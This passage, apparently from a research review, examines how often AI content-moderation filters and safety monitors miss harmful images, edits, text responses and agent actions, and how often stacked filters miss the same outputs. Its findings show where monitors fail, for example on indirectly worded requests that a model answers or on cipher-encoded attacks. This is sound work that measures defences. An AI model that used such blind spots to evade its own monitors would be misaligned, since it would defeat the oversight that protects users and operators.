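Whether a filter is wrong to flag an artistic nude also depends on the rule it enforces. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), three classifiers flagged between 7% and 48% of the images in two collections. The researchers counted every flag as a false alarm, but the flags would be correct under a rule against all nudity.

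Large AI services also differ in which images they block. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) tested AI models on standard sets of photos that psychologists use to provoke emotions. GPT-4.1 blocked only sexual images and nudity. Gemini 2.5 Flash also blocked gore, including accident victims and people with severe cuts to the face or body. A patient who wants to sharpen a photo of a wound before sending it to a doctor might therefore be blocked by one service but not another.

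Filters that read a written policy should cope with such differences, because the operator can change the text. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 265 images and 28 policies. Nearly every image was allowed under some policies and banned under others. For example, one policy permits nudity in medical or educational settings, while a family-safe policy bans it everywhere. The test paired cases that had the same image but different correct verdicts, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both right. A model that always gave an image the same verdict, whatever the policy, would score zero.

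| Model | Average F1 | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 1.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 36.1% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% |

Operators can rewrite ShieldGemma 2's policy, but its score suggests that doing so rarely changes the verdict correctly. The two general-purpose models did much better but still got only about half the pairs right. The researchers trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, on similar pairs, so its lead isn't surprising. The test concentrates on borderline images, so these percentages would probably be higher on ordinary traffic.

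In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied five policies, from very permissive to very strict, to the same images. The share that counted as unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%. Llama Guard was 100% accurate under the most permissive policy, which banned none of the images. Under three of the other four, its F1 was exactly zero, which means its recall was also zero and it caught none of the harmful images. Some of the policies were deliberately odd (the strictest bans pictures of kissing), but Llama Guard also caught nothing under one that Piao and colleagues describe as close to mainstream norms.

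The filter QwenGuard-7B scored 84.6% on its developers' own benchmark and 43.6% on UnsafeBench. The two benchmarks differ in both policy and images, so it's unclear from these scores how much each difference contributed to the drop.

### Editing an uploaded photo

Harm in an image edit can come from the instruction, the uploaded picture or what the model adds. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built EditSafetyBench, which uses no adversarial prompts, to test how editing services handle the first two. They took 330 safe and 330 unsafe images from UnsafeBench and paired each with the same nine instructions. Three were neutral, such as improving the quality or adjusting the brightness. Three asked the system to hide or anonymise sensitive content, and three openly asked it to make the image more harmful or help spread it.

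The table shows the share of requests that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini blocked. The last row comes from a separate check with 200 ordinary photos.

| Type of request | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Edits with a stated harmful aim | 87.1% | 81.6% |
| Neutral edits to unsafe images | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Neutral edits to safe images | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Edits to hide sensitive content in unsafe images | 20.2% | 20.5% |
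| Neutral or protective edits to ordinary photos | 3.6% | 0.7% |

Both services responded mainly to the text. When the instruction stated a harmful aim, they blocked it almost equally often whether the image was safe or unsafe. With a neutral instruction, an unsafe image raised the block rate by only about 14 to 16 percentage points. They also blocked about a fifth of the requests to make unsafe images less harmful by hiding sensitive content.

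Sexual images were an exception. Across all nine instructions, Gemini allowed 24.4% of edits to unsafe sexual images and 65.2% of edits to safe images in that category. GPT allowed 14.8% and 60.4%, respectively. For hateful images, GPT allowed slightly more edits to unsafe images than to safe ones. These results fit the earlier evidence that image filters detect nudity better than most other harms.

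Alibaba's Qwen service blocked 7.2% of the edits with a stated harmful aim. A copy of the underlying model that the researchers ran themselves blocked none, so the service's protection came from the filters around the model.

#### Is an allowed neutral edit a miss?

Gemini allowed about three-quarters of neutral edits, such as brightness adjustments, to unsafe images. Yang and colleagues recorded whether a system returned an edited image but did not judge the image itself, so this figure is not the share of harmful outputs that Gemini's filters missed. They also call the right response to such requests debatable, because the harmful content already exists and the edit may add nothing to it.

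Whether returning a brightened picture of a mutilated body counts as a miss depends on the service's rule. It is a miss if the rule bans gore in any output, even though the user supplied the picture, but it is correct if the rule only bans creating new harm.

Let s be the share of returned images that break the service's own rule, and assume that every blocked request would have produced a forbidden image. The recall of Gemini's whole safety stack on these requests would then be 0.242 / (0.242 + 0.758s):

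| Returned images that break the rule (s) | Recall of the safety stack |
|---|---|
| 100% | 24% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 10% | 76% |

The value of s is probably below 100%, because the labels follow an old OpenAI content policy under which images of politicians, ballot boxes or people with health problems could count as unsafe. A neutral edit to a photo of a hospital patient could therefore appear in the "unsafe" row, although few services would want to block it.

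Companies' written policies also don't always match what their models block. According to the researchers' survey, OpenAI's policy explicitly restricts political content and Google's doesn't address it. But GPT allowed 70.4% of edits to the unsafe political images, while Gemini allowed only 34.8%.

The choice of images probably makes the systems look better than they are. Yang and colleagues selected the unsafe images that OpenAI's moderation tool had scored highest, to avoid borderline cases. Unsafe images that the tool missed were therefore less likely to be in the test. If other filters tend to miss similar images, they would do worse on a random selection of unsafe images.

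### The missing test on private photos

No published test appears to report an output filter's recall on edits of private photos such as selfies, beach pictures, family snapshots or medical images. Such a test would need photos from people who had agreed to it, and harmful edits of those photos made with the filters switched off. Researchers could not lawfully make some of the most important test cases, such as sexual edits of children's photos.

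The closest substitute for users' own photos is a separate check by Yang and colleagues on 200 real photos from MagicBrush, an image-editing research dataset. Gemini and GPT rarely blocked harmless edits to these photos. For edits with a stated harmful aim, Gemini blocked 88.8%, about the same as in the main test, but GPT blocked only 68.5%, down from 81.6%. GPT therefore blocked both harmless and harmful edits less often on ordinary photos than in the main test, as it would with a higher threshold for blocking.

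A harmful instruction doesn't always produce a harmful picture, so the 68.5% doesn't measure recall. For example, an instruction to make a photo more shocking may have little effect if the photo shows a bowl of fruit. Somebody would have to look at the edits GPT returned to count the misses.

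## Recall of filters on text responses

Published recall figures for text filters often measure performance on users' requests, not chatbots' answers. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports an average recall of 90.5% and a false-alarm rate of 4.3% over seven benchmarks for the smaller of its two filters, but that filter reads only requests. Filters that check both requests and answers usually do worse on answers.

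### How judging a response differs from judging a request

According to *CourtGuard* (2026), the WildGuard benchmark separately assesses whether a request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused, because a harmful request can get a harmless response and vice versa. Even a response that contains a refusal can be harmful, since some begin by refusing and then give the harmful information anyway.

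A filter may need to read the conversation to interpret an answer. "Use twice as much and leave it overnight" could be advice about a stain or about a poison. But a filter that also reads the request may flag a refusal because the request was alarming. Many benchmarks pair each answer with a single request, so they don't test answers whose meaning depends on a long conversation.

Streaming requires a filter to check unfinished text, so *AERIC* (2026) tests finished and partial answers separately. For partial answers, it runs two ordinary guards after every eight tokens (words or word fragments) and records when each first flags the answer.

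Current benchmarks may make early detection look easier than it is. ResponseGuard, the sentence-by-sentence filter described earlier, typically stopped harmful answers 7% of the way through, and Na explains that these answers tend to become harmful in the first sentence or two. In a long story that turns sexual near the end, the filter would have to detect a late change.

### Precision and recall in TRACE

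*TRACE*, a benchmark from August 2026, tested 18 guards on requests, final responses and reasoning traces, the working text that some models generate before they answer. The harmless requests came from real conversations in WildChat, and the harmful ones from S-Eval, a safety test set that rewrites requests using ten attack strategies. Four models answered them, two of which the researchers had modified to suppress refusals. Of the 5,000 responses, 45% were unsafe according to a majority vote of three large language models.

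Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B did best on final responses, with 89.4% recall, 83.1% precision and a false-alarm rate of 14.8%. For most other guards, the paper gives F1 scores and describes whether they lean towards precision or recall, which is enough to put bounds on their recall. Recall must be at least F1 / (2 − F1), because precision cannot exceed 100%. If precision is higher than recall, recall must also be below F1.

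| Guard | F1 on responses | Leans towards | Range for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 81.4% | Precision | 69–81% |
| NemotronGuard | 80.8% | Precision | 68–81% |
| WildGuard | 69.9% | Precision | 54–70% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66.0% | Precision | 49–66% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.9% | Precision | 46–63% |
| Llama Guard 1 | 34.7% | Precision | 21–35% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 63.4% | Recall | 63–100% |
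| ShieldGemma (9B) | 57.9% | Recall | 58–90% |

The guards that favor precision raise fewer false alarms but miss many harmful answers, while Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma block many harmless ones. Four of the 18 guards had a lower F1 on this benchmark than a filter that flagged every response, which would score about 62%.

Llama Guard 3 did much better on the internal English benchmarks of its developer, Meta, with an F1 of 93.9% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, according to *RSafe* (2025). If half of those test items were harmful, its recall was about 92%. The gap between that and 49–66% could come from different policies, different test items, and the guard's training on data similar to Meta's tests.

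TRACE's scores may also be a poor guide to everyday use. Some of its attacks encode the request, for example with a simple cipher, and YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 fell to 35% on responses to those requests. Ordinary users don't do this, so recall on their conversations could be higher. But the two modified models may answer blatant requests that a commercial chatbot would refuse, which could inflate recall, as may have happened with Sora 2's helpful-only model.

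The guards did even worse on reasoning traces, with an average F1 of 66.3%, compared with 70.5% on final responses and 75.8% on requests. In one example, a model worked out in its trace how to hide mace from airport security, then refused to help. Because a trace can be harmful even when the final answer is not, a service that shows users the reasoning would need to filter it too.

### Why recall tends to be lower on responses

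Chegini and colleagues found lower recall on most response sets than on requests. Na argues that responses should suit a simple classifier, because the evidence of harm is usually in the text, whereas a request may require the guard to infer the user's intent. The table gives the recall of Chegini and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama-3-8B guard, without its reasoning step, at two fixed false-alarm rates.

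| Test set | What the guard judges | Recall at 1% false alarms | Recall at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Requests | 63.0% | 40.1% |
| WildGuardTest | Requests | 60.2% | 33.3% |
| AegisSafetyTest | Requests | 53.4% | 50.4% |
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | Text entries, treated as requests | 42.1% | 14.4% |
| XSTest | Responses | 78.2% | 55.1% |
| BeaverTails | Responses | 30.7% | 8.2% |
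| WildGuardTest | Responses | 21.2% | 2.8% |
| HarmBench | Responses | 21.2% | 9.5% |
| SafeRLHF | Responses | 13.0% | 5.8% |

WildGuardTest offers the closest comparison because it contains both requests and responses. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the guard caught 60% of the harmful requests but only 21% of the harmful responses.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) found a similar drop for the LLM Guard tool on test cases based on the rules of US bar associations. When the tool judged whole conversations instead of requests alone, its recall fell from 47% to 32% on one set, from 40% to 20% on another and from 44% to 20% on a third. Its false-alarm rate was at most 0.5% throughout, so extra caution about false alarms doesn't explain the drop. Recall may have fallen because answers add a lot of harmless text around the harmful part.

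Wrong labels could also explain some of the low recall at strict false-alarm rates. Suppose that 5% of the responses labelled harmless are really harmful, and that a perfect guard gives them the same range of scores as the other harmful responses. To flag only 1% of the responses labelled harmless, the operator must raise the threshold until the guard catches only a fifth of the mislabelled ones. The guard will then catch only a fifth of the correctly labelled harmful responses too, for a measured recall of 20%. The low figures for responses therefore don't show that the guards are that bad, particularly on sets where people disagree about what counts as harmful.

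### Similar F1, very different recall

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares LeanGuard, a single-pass guard, with GuardReasoner-1B, which reasons before each verdict. Their average F1 scores were close, at 82.9% and 82.1%, but at a 1% false-alarm rate LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and GuardReasoner-1B caught 10.1%. These figures don't separate requests from responses, so LeanGuard's recall on responses alone could be lower.

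Even the 44.8% figure comes from a benchmark with limits. LeanGuard matched GuardReasoner-1B's average F1 when it read only the first 512 tokens of each item, which Na attributes to benchmarks that are short or put the decisive content early. A filter that reads only 512 tokens could not catch harmful content later in a long answer.

On responses alone, ResponseGuard averaged an F1 of 79.7% over five sets of text. Its scores ranged from 69.6% on SafeRLHF to 91.9% on XSTest, so a developer who tested only on XSTest would get a much better impression of the filter than one who tested only on SafeRLHF.

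With its threshold at 0.5, ResponseGuard interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished streaming and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. It also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers. Na chose this threshold to intercept harmful answers early, and says a real service would accept lower recall to reduce false alarms.

Checking an answer repeatedly gives a filter more chances to raise a false alarm. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, a harmless answer checked after each of its 20 sentences would have an 18% chance of interruption. In practice, successive checks cover much of the same text, so the errors overlap and the increase is smaller. The relevant figure for a streaming filter is the share of harmless answers it interrupts at any point, which can still be higher than the false-alarm rate measured on finished answers.

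### Benchmarks with too much harmful text

The next table applies these results to the running example of a million outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. The guards were tested on different test sets, so the table doesn't rank them.

| Guard and setting | Recall | False-alarm rate | Harmful outputs missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B, final responses | 89.4% | 14.8% | 106 | about 147,500 | 0.6% |
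| ResponseGuard, streaming | 95.0% | 28.5% | 50 | about 284,700 | 0.3% |
| LeanGuard, 1% limit | 44.8% | 1% | 552 | 9,990 | 4.3% |
| Reasoning guard, 1% limit | 10.1% | 1% | 899 | 9,990 | 1.0% |

YuFeng-XGuard raises about one false alarm for every five harmful responses it catches on the benchmark, where nearly half the responses are harmful, but about 165 false alarms for every catch in this stream. An operator could not run it at that setting, and so would not get its 89.4% recall in practice. The useful figure would be its recall at a threshold high enough to make false alarms tolerable.

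The harmless items in a benchmark can also differ from ordinary conversations. Researchers often include borderline cases on purpose, such as a question about killing a computer process. Suppose that 2% of harmless outputs in ordinary use are borderline, and that a filter flags 10% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Its false-alarm rate is about 0.3% in ordinary use, but 10% on a benchmark that contains only borderline cases. If the operator set the threshold to allow 1% false alarms on that benchmark, the filter would miss more harmful outputs than necessary.

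TRACE partly avoids this problem by using harmless requests from real conversations. But its 14.8% false-alarm rate for YuFeng-XGuard covers both answers to those requests and harmless answers to harmful requests. A rate for answers to those harmless requests alone would be more informative.

To measure recall at a realistic false-alarm rate, a developer could run the filter on 100,000 randomly selected responses from ordinary use and adjust the threshold until it flagged about 1,000. Reviewers would check those flags, because some would be correct. If 0.1% of the responses were harmful, a filter with 90% recall would catch about 90 of the 100 harmful ones. The other 910 or so flags would be false alarms, a rate of about 0.9%. The developer could then apply the same threshold to a separate set of harmful responses and report the share caught.

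The review matters more at stricter limits. If the filter flagged only 100 of the 100,000 responses, as many as 90 of those flags could be correct. The false-alarm rate would then be about 0.01%, but a developer who assumed every flag was a false alarm would report 0.1%.

The harmful examples in a test also have to resemble what the service produces. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) tested a pattern-matching guard on 29 drafts and found 73.3% precision and 68.8% recall, which is consistent with 11 catches, five misses and four false alarms. Ten of the violations were clear, so if the guard caught all of those, it caught only one of the six harder ones. The researchers wrote many of the test cases to slip past the guard, and according to the paper, the results do not show how often it fails on real traffic.

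### Tests on real conversations

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system OpenAI built to detect harmful content, including rare kinds, in real traffic. The system used active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples that people label next. This makes reviewers more likely to find rare kinds of harmful text, and OpenAI reported that the resulting classifiers outperformed off-the-shelf ones. Examples chosen this way are useful for training, but they are not a random sample, so measuring recall on them wouldn't give the recall on all traffic.

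Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, used a random sample of the opening requests that people sent to a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna in spring 2023. Of 10,166 requests, 7.1% were toxic, and 1.75% of all requests were attempts to trick the chatbot into misbehaving. Existing filters did badly:

| Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 84.3% | 11.7% |
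| Google's Perspective API | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% |

The first three were trained mostly on text unlike chatbot requests or used cautious thresholds, and they missed most of the toxic requests. HateBERT caught more, but nearly all its flags were wrong. A small model trained on ToxicChat itself had 68.7% recall and 75.9% precision, which suggests the unfamiliar style of the requests was a large part of the problem.

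To save labour, Lin and colleagues treated requests with very low Perspective scores as harmless without reading them. In a trial, this rule missed one of 48 toxic requests, but with so few examples the true miss rate could be as high as about 11%. Any toxic requests the rule missed are absent from the recall figures, which is a mild case of verification bias.

Filters have improved a lot on ToxicChat since 2023. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 79.9% for the smaller model. That implies a recall of at least 66%, compared with 11.7% for OpenAI's 2023 filter. The fine-tuned guard from Chegini and colleagues had a recall of 63% at a 1% false-alarm rate, though its training data included examples from ToxicChat.

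Some of the remaining errors come from disagreements about what counts as harmful. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that classifiers trained on WildGuard's data flagged two ToxicChat requests that are labeled harmless in that dataset, one for bikini wallpapers and one for a love story in which the girl dies. The flags are reasonable under WildGuard's rules, according to the paper, but they lower the classifiers' F1.

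ToxicChat's labels describe users' requests, so none of these figures is the recall of an output filter. Lin and colleagues also trained a model to detect toxic requests from the chatbot's answers alone, and its recall was 58.7%. That figure is not the recall for harmful answers either, because a toxic request can get a harmless answer.

OpenAI has tested its free moderation model, omni-moderation, on both production and public data but publishes results only for the public data. Besides the AUPRC scores already mentioned, the published results include 0.747 for advice on illicit acts and 0.673 for self-harm instructions, two kinds of text that a chatbot might produce. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful items, so these scores are hard to compare without knowing how common each category was in the test data.

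OpenAI also reports an internal test of gpt-oss-safeguard in which the larger model was 46.3% accurate and the smaller one 43.6%. The test counts a verdict as correct only if the model correctly applies every policy it has received. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, a model that applied each policy correctly 92.6% of the time would score 46.3%. The number of policies is unknown, and the score doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms.

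Measuring everyday recall directly would require human labels for a random sample of real answers, which these published results don't include. TRACE uses real requests from WildChat but newly generated answers, and the flag rates for WildChat's original answers come from classifiers.

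## Whether stacked filters miss the same outputs

A second filter is useful to the extent that it catches harmful outputs the first one misses. It may catch a much smaller share of these than of harmful outputs in general, because whatever made them hard for the first filter to detect may also make them hard for the second.

### The arithmetic of joint misses

The misses of two filters, A and B, are independent if B is equally likely to miss a harmful output whether or not A missed it. The share of harmful outputs that both miss is then A's miss rate multiplied by B's. If each independently misses 10% of the 1,000 harmful outputs in the running example, ten get past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends the rule to any number of layers by multiplying all their miss rates.

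If the misses are correlated, the formula gains a covariance term:

joint miss rate = ab + φ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Here φ is the correlation between the two filters' misses. It is 0 when they are independent and 1 when both filters miss exactly the same outputs. For two filters that each miss 10%:

| Correlation (φ) | Joint misses among 1,000 harmful outputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 37 |
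| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

A correlation of 0.1 is weak by most standards, but it nearly doubles the joint misses. Correlation matters even more with more layers. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, because nine of the techniques then add nothing.

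If filters share even a small blind spot, multiplying their miss rates can underestimate how often they all miss the same output. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, states that when each barrier in a protective system rarely fails by itself, even a minor common cause can account for most of the joint failures. Suppose that neither filter can recognise 20 of the 1,000 harmful outputs, and that misses on the other 980 are independent. Each filter still misses 100 in total, but both now miss about 27 of the same outputs instead of ten. A third filter with the same blind spot would reduce the 27 to 21, and adding more such filters could not reduce it below 20.

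### Why hard items defeat more than one layer

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. One proposal for making critical software reliable was to have several teams write the same program separately, then choose each answer by a vote across the programs' outputs. The expected gain in reliability depended on the programs failing independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson describe a 1980s test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight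 and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests.

Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 times, and a program from Irvine failed on all the same tests. If the two had failed independently, they would probably not have shared any failures.

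Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases once the computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. In a questionnaire, the students named similar parts of the task as the hardest. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of any problem may be harder than others, though they warn that their result might not extend to other programs.

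The same reasoning applies to filters, even ones with no code or training data in common. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 harmful outputs are easy to recognise and 100 are hard, and that within each group the two filters' misses are independent:

| | Outputs | Missed by each filter | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 18 (2%) | 0.4 |
| Hard | 100 | 82 (82%) | 67 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 68 |

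Each filter has 90% recall, but together they miss 68 outputs instead of the ten expected if their misses were independent. Most of the outputs filter A missed are hard to detect, so filter B catches only 32% of them. The covariance between the filters' misses comes entirely from differences in difficulty. If d is the chance that each filter misses a particular output, the joint miss rate is the average of d², which equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of d.

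### The overlap in ChatGPT Images 2.0

The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, unusually, gives enough detail to compare what two filters miss. For every image that its grader judged forbidden, OpenAI recorded whether the output filter and the prompt filter would each have caught it.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by both filters | 469 | 173 |
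| Caught only by the output filter | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the prompt filter | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Joint misses that independence predicts | 20 | 56 |

In standard mode, the output filter missed 87 images and the prompt filter missed 156. If the misses were independent, both filters would be expected to miss about 20 of the same images (87 × 156 / 685). They both missed 27, and independent misses would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 15. In thinking mode, the output filter missed 107 images and the prompt filter missed 242. About 56 joint misses would be expected if they were independent, and there were 58. The correlation between the two filters' misses was 0.08 in standard mode and 0.02 in thinking mode.

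The prompt filter's recall was not much lower on the images the output filter missed. In standard mode, the prompt filter caught 78% of the images the output filter caught and 69% of those it missed. In thinking mode, it caught 48% and 46%.

The filters' misses were closest to independent in thinking mode, yet adding the prompt filter helped less there than in standard mode. In thinking mode, it caught fewer than half of the forbidden images, and adding it cut the misses by 46%, from 107 to 58. In standard mode, it cut them by 69%, from 87 to 27.

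Grading errors might make the two filters look more or less correlated than they are. If the grader wrongly labelled seven harmless images as forbidden and both filters passed them, removing those images would leave 20 joint misses in standard mode, against a prediction of about 18. The grader could also have missed forbidden images that got past both filters. If there were 20 of these, the true number of joint misses would be 47, against a prediction of 27.

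When people create billions of images, a small increase in the joint miss rate can let through many more forbidden ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the November announcement of a newer model, reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. If one in 1,000 were forbidden before filtering (an invented figure), a joint miss rate of 3.9% instead of 2.9% would let through about 40,000 more forbidden images a week.

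### When the model avoids the easy violations

Because OpenAI trained the thinking model to avoid forbidden images where it can, the filters may receive fewer forbidden images in that mode, but ones that are harder to detect. This selection effect would lower the filters' recall even if the filters were unchanged.

Grading errors could explain most of the ten-point drop in the output filter's recall. They cannot explain the much larger drop in the prompt filter's recall, from 77.2% in standard mode to 47.8% in thinking mode. Suppose the grader wrongly labelled 1% of harmless images as forbidden, and the prompt filter passed the prompts behind all of them. Without those images, the prompt filter's recall would still fall from 80% to 56%.

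The fall in recall almost cancelled the model's improvement:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images that broke the rules | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those that both filters missed | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Forbidden images that got through, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |
| Final safe share | 99.1% | 99.2% |

If the joint miss rate had stayed at 3.9% in thinking mode, about 18 forbidden images would have got through instead of 58. The two filters' misses barely overlapped with each other but overlapped considerably with the model's own failures.

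Grading errors could also explain why the final shares are so similar, but they probably account for a minority of the joint misses. The same pattern would appear if the grader wrongly labelled about 0.85% of all images as forbidden and both filters correctly passed them. But if every joint miss were a grading error, the filters would never have missed the same forbidden image, even though in standard mode the output filter alone missed 60 and the prompt filter alone missed 129. If their misses on truly forbidden images are independent, those counts imply about 17 real joint misses in standard mode and, by the same calculation, 52 in thinking mode.

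### Monitors and the requests a model answers

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, September 2026) examines the same overlap for text. Karne argues that recall on a whole set of harmful requests is misleading, because catching a request that the model would have refused anyway adds nothing. The useful figure is recall on the harmful requests that the model answers.

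Karne collected 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and prepared blunt, direct and indirect versions of each. The indirect versions imply the aim without stating it. A language model wrote the versions that the test sets lacked. Two people checked a sample of 100 and judged that the intent stayed the same in 97% and 100% of cases.

Google's Gemma 4 model then received each version eight times, and Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

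Karne ran seven monitors on the same requests. Four were text guards, and the other three (two probes and a method called Latent Guard) used Gemma's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a request. All seven check only the request, so they are prompt filters rather than output filters. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary WildChat prompts.

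| Monitor | Direct requests: refused | Direct requests: answered | Indirect requests: refused | Indirect requests: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 78% | 39% | 63% | 55% |
| WildGuard | 89% | 73% | 63% | 47% |
| Qwen3Guard | 91% | 69% | 55% | 26% |
| Latent Guard | 78% | 28% | 66% | 24% |
| Attention probe | 97% | 68% | 71% | 22% |
| Linear probe | 84% | 35% | 67% | 21% |
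| Llama Guard 3 | 83% | 35% | 26% | 4% |

Every monitor had higher recall on requests that Gemma refused than on those it answered. The direct requests most resemble plain requests in everyday use. Many of the indirect ones are closer to disguised requests, although people also phrase things indirectly when they have nothing to hide.

Each text guard missed two to three times as many of the direct requests that Gemma answered as it would have if its misses had been independent of Gemma's. Qwen3Guard, for example, missed about 11% of all direct requests. At that rate, it would have missed eight of the 71 that Gemma answered, but it missed 22.

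Gemma may have answered the milder requests, which a guard might reasonably pass, so Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, the text guards together still caught refused requests more often than answered ones. Two automated graders also judged at least one of Gemma's answers harmful for 86% of the requests that it refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly.

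Karne traces the overlap to Gemma and the monitors both using explicit wording as a shortcut for recognizing harm. To test this, Karne changed Qwen3Guard's activations as blunter wording would, without changing the request's text. The guard's flag rate on answered indirect requests rose from 26% to 100%. A change calculated only from harmless requests raised it to 96%, so the guard was reacting largely to bluntness itself.

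Training can weaken the shortcut. After fine-tuning on all three versions of harmful requests, Qwen3Guard's recall rose from 24% to 98% on new indirect requests that had been answered, but it then flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding harmless requests at all three levels to the training data cut that false positive rate to 1.1% and lowered recall to 89%.

#### Stacking at a fixed false-alarm rate

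Karne then combined the monitors into a stack that flagged a request if any one of them did. The test used the 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly.

| Setup | False-alarm rate | Requests missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single monitor (gpt-oss-safeguard) | 1% | 153 |
| Best pair (gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard), each at its own 1% threshold | 1.8% | 108 |
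| gpt-oss-safeguard alone with a lower threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| Best pair, with thresholds raised to keep the total at 1% | 1% | 163 |
| All seven monitors, with thresholds raised in the same way | 1% | 184 |

The best pair appeared to cut misses by 29%, but it also raised more false alarms. Lowering the threshold of gpt-oss-safeguard alone achieved most of that improvement. When Karne held the total false-alarm rate at 1%, none of the 21 possible pairs beat the best single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' scores, instead of flagging an output whenever either monitor did, helped only the pair in the table, which then missed 133 outputs.

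Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than they would have if their misses were independent. But stacking failed mainly because each monitor needed a higher threshold to keep the pair's combined false alarms at the fixed rate. Even with independent misses, the best pair would have missed about 149 requests at that rate, only slightly fewer than the 153 for one monitor.

The count of 15 pairs also understates how much the monitors' misses overlap across all requests, because Karne tested stacking only on requests that Gemma had failed to refuse, which tend to be hard for every monitor. In the example of easy and hard outputs, the two filters missed hard outputs independently of each other, but across all outputs they missed the same ones far more often than their overall recall would suggest.

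### Different evidence and fixed false alarms

A second layer looks valuable in OpenAI's results but almost useless in Karne's. One likely reason is that OpenAI uses one filter to check the request and another to check the picture, whereas Karne's monitors all classify the same request, using either its text or Gemma's activations.

An October 2026 study of AI agents supports this explanation. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested gates that check an agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. The gates were a set of 174 fixed rules that match text patterns and four large language models acting as judges. Yang ran them on 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. Nobody had adapted the actions to get past the gates.

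Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. For the rules and one judge, 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the overlap.

The table compares these pairs with the earlier ones. For Karne's best pair, it uses each monitor's own 1% threshold.

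| Pair of layers | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed | Correlation (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0, standard mode: prompt filter and output filter | 2.9% | 3.9% | 0.08 |
| Images 2.0, thinking mode: prompt filter and output filter | 12.0% | 12.5% | 0.02 |
| Karne: gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard | 22.9% | 31.4% | 0.34 |
| Yang: two language-model judges | 1.1% | 5.2% | 0.43 |
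| Yang: fixed rules and one judge | 1.4% | 1.3% | −0.02 |

The correlations are near zero where the two layers use different evidence or work in very different ways, and substantial where two language models judge the same text. Five pairs from three studies are too few to establish a general pattern. Yang also stresses that the margins of error are wide, so finding no correlation between the rules and the judges does not prove that they are independent. The rules' misses did overlap with the judges' on another team's collection of risky code, where every gate missed most cases.

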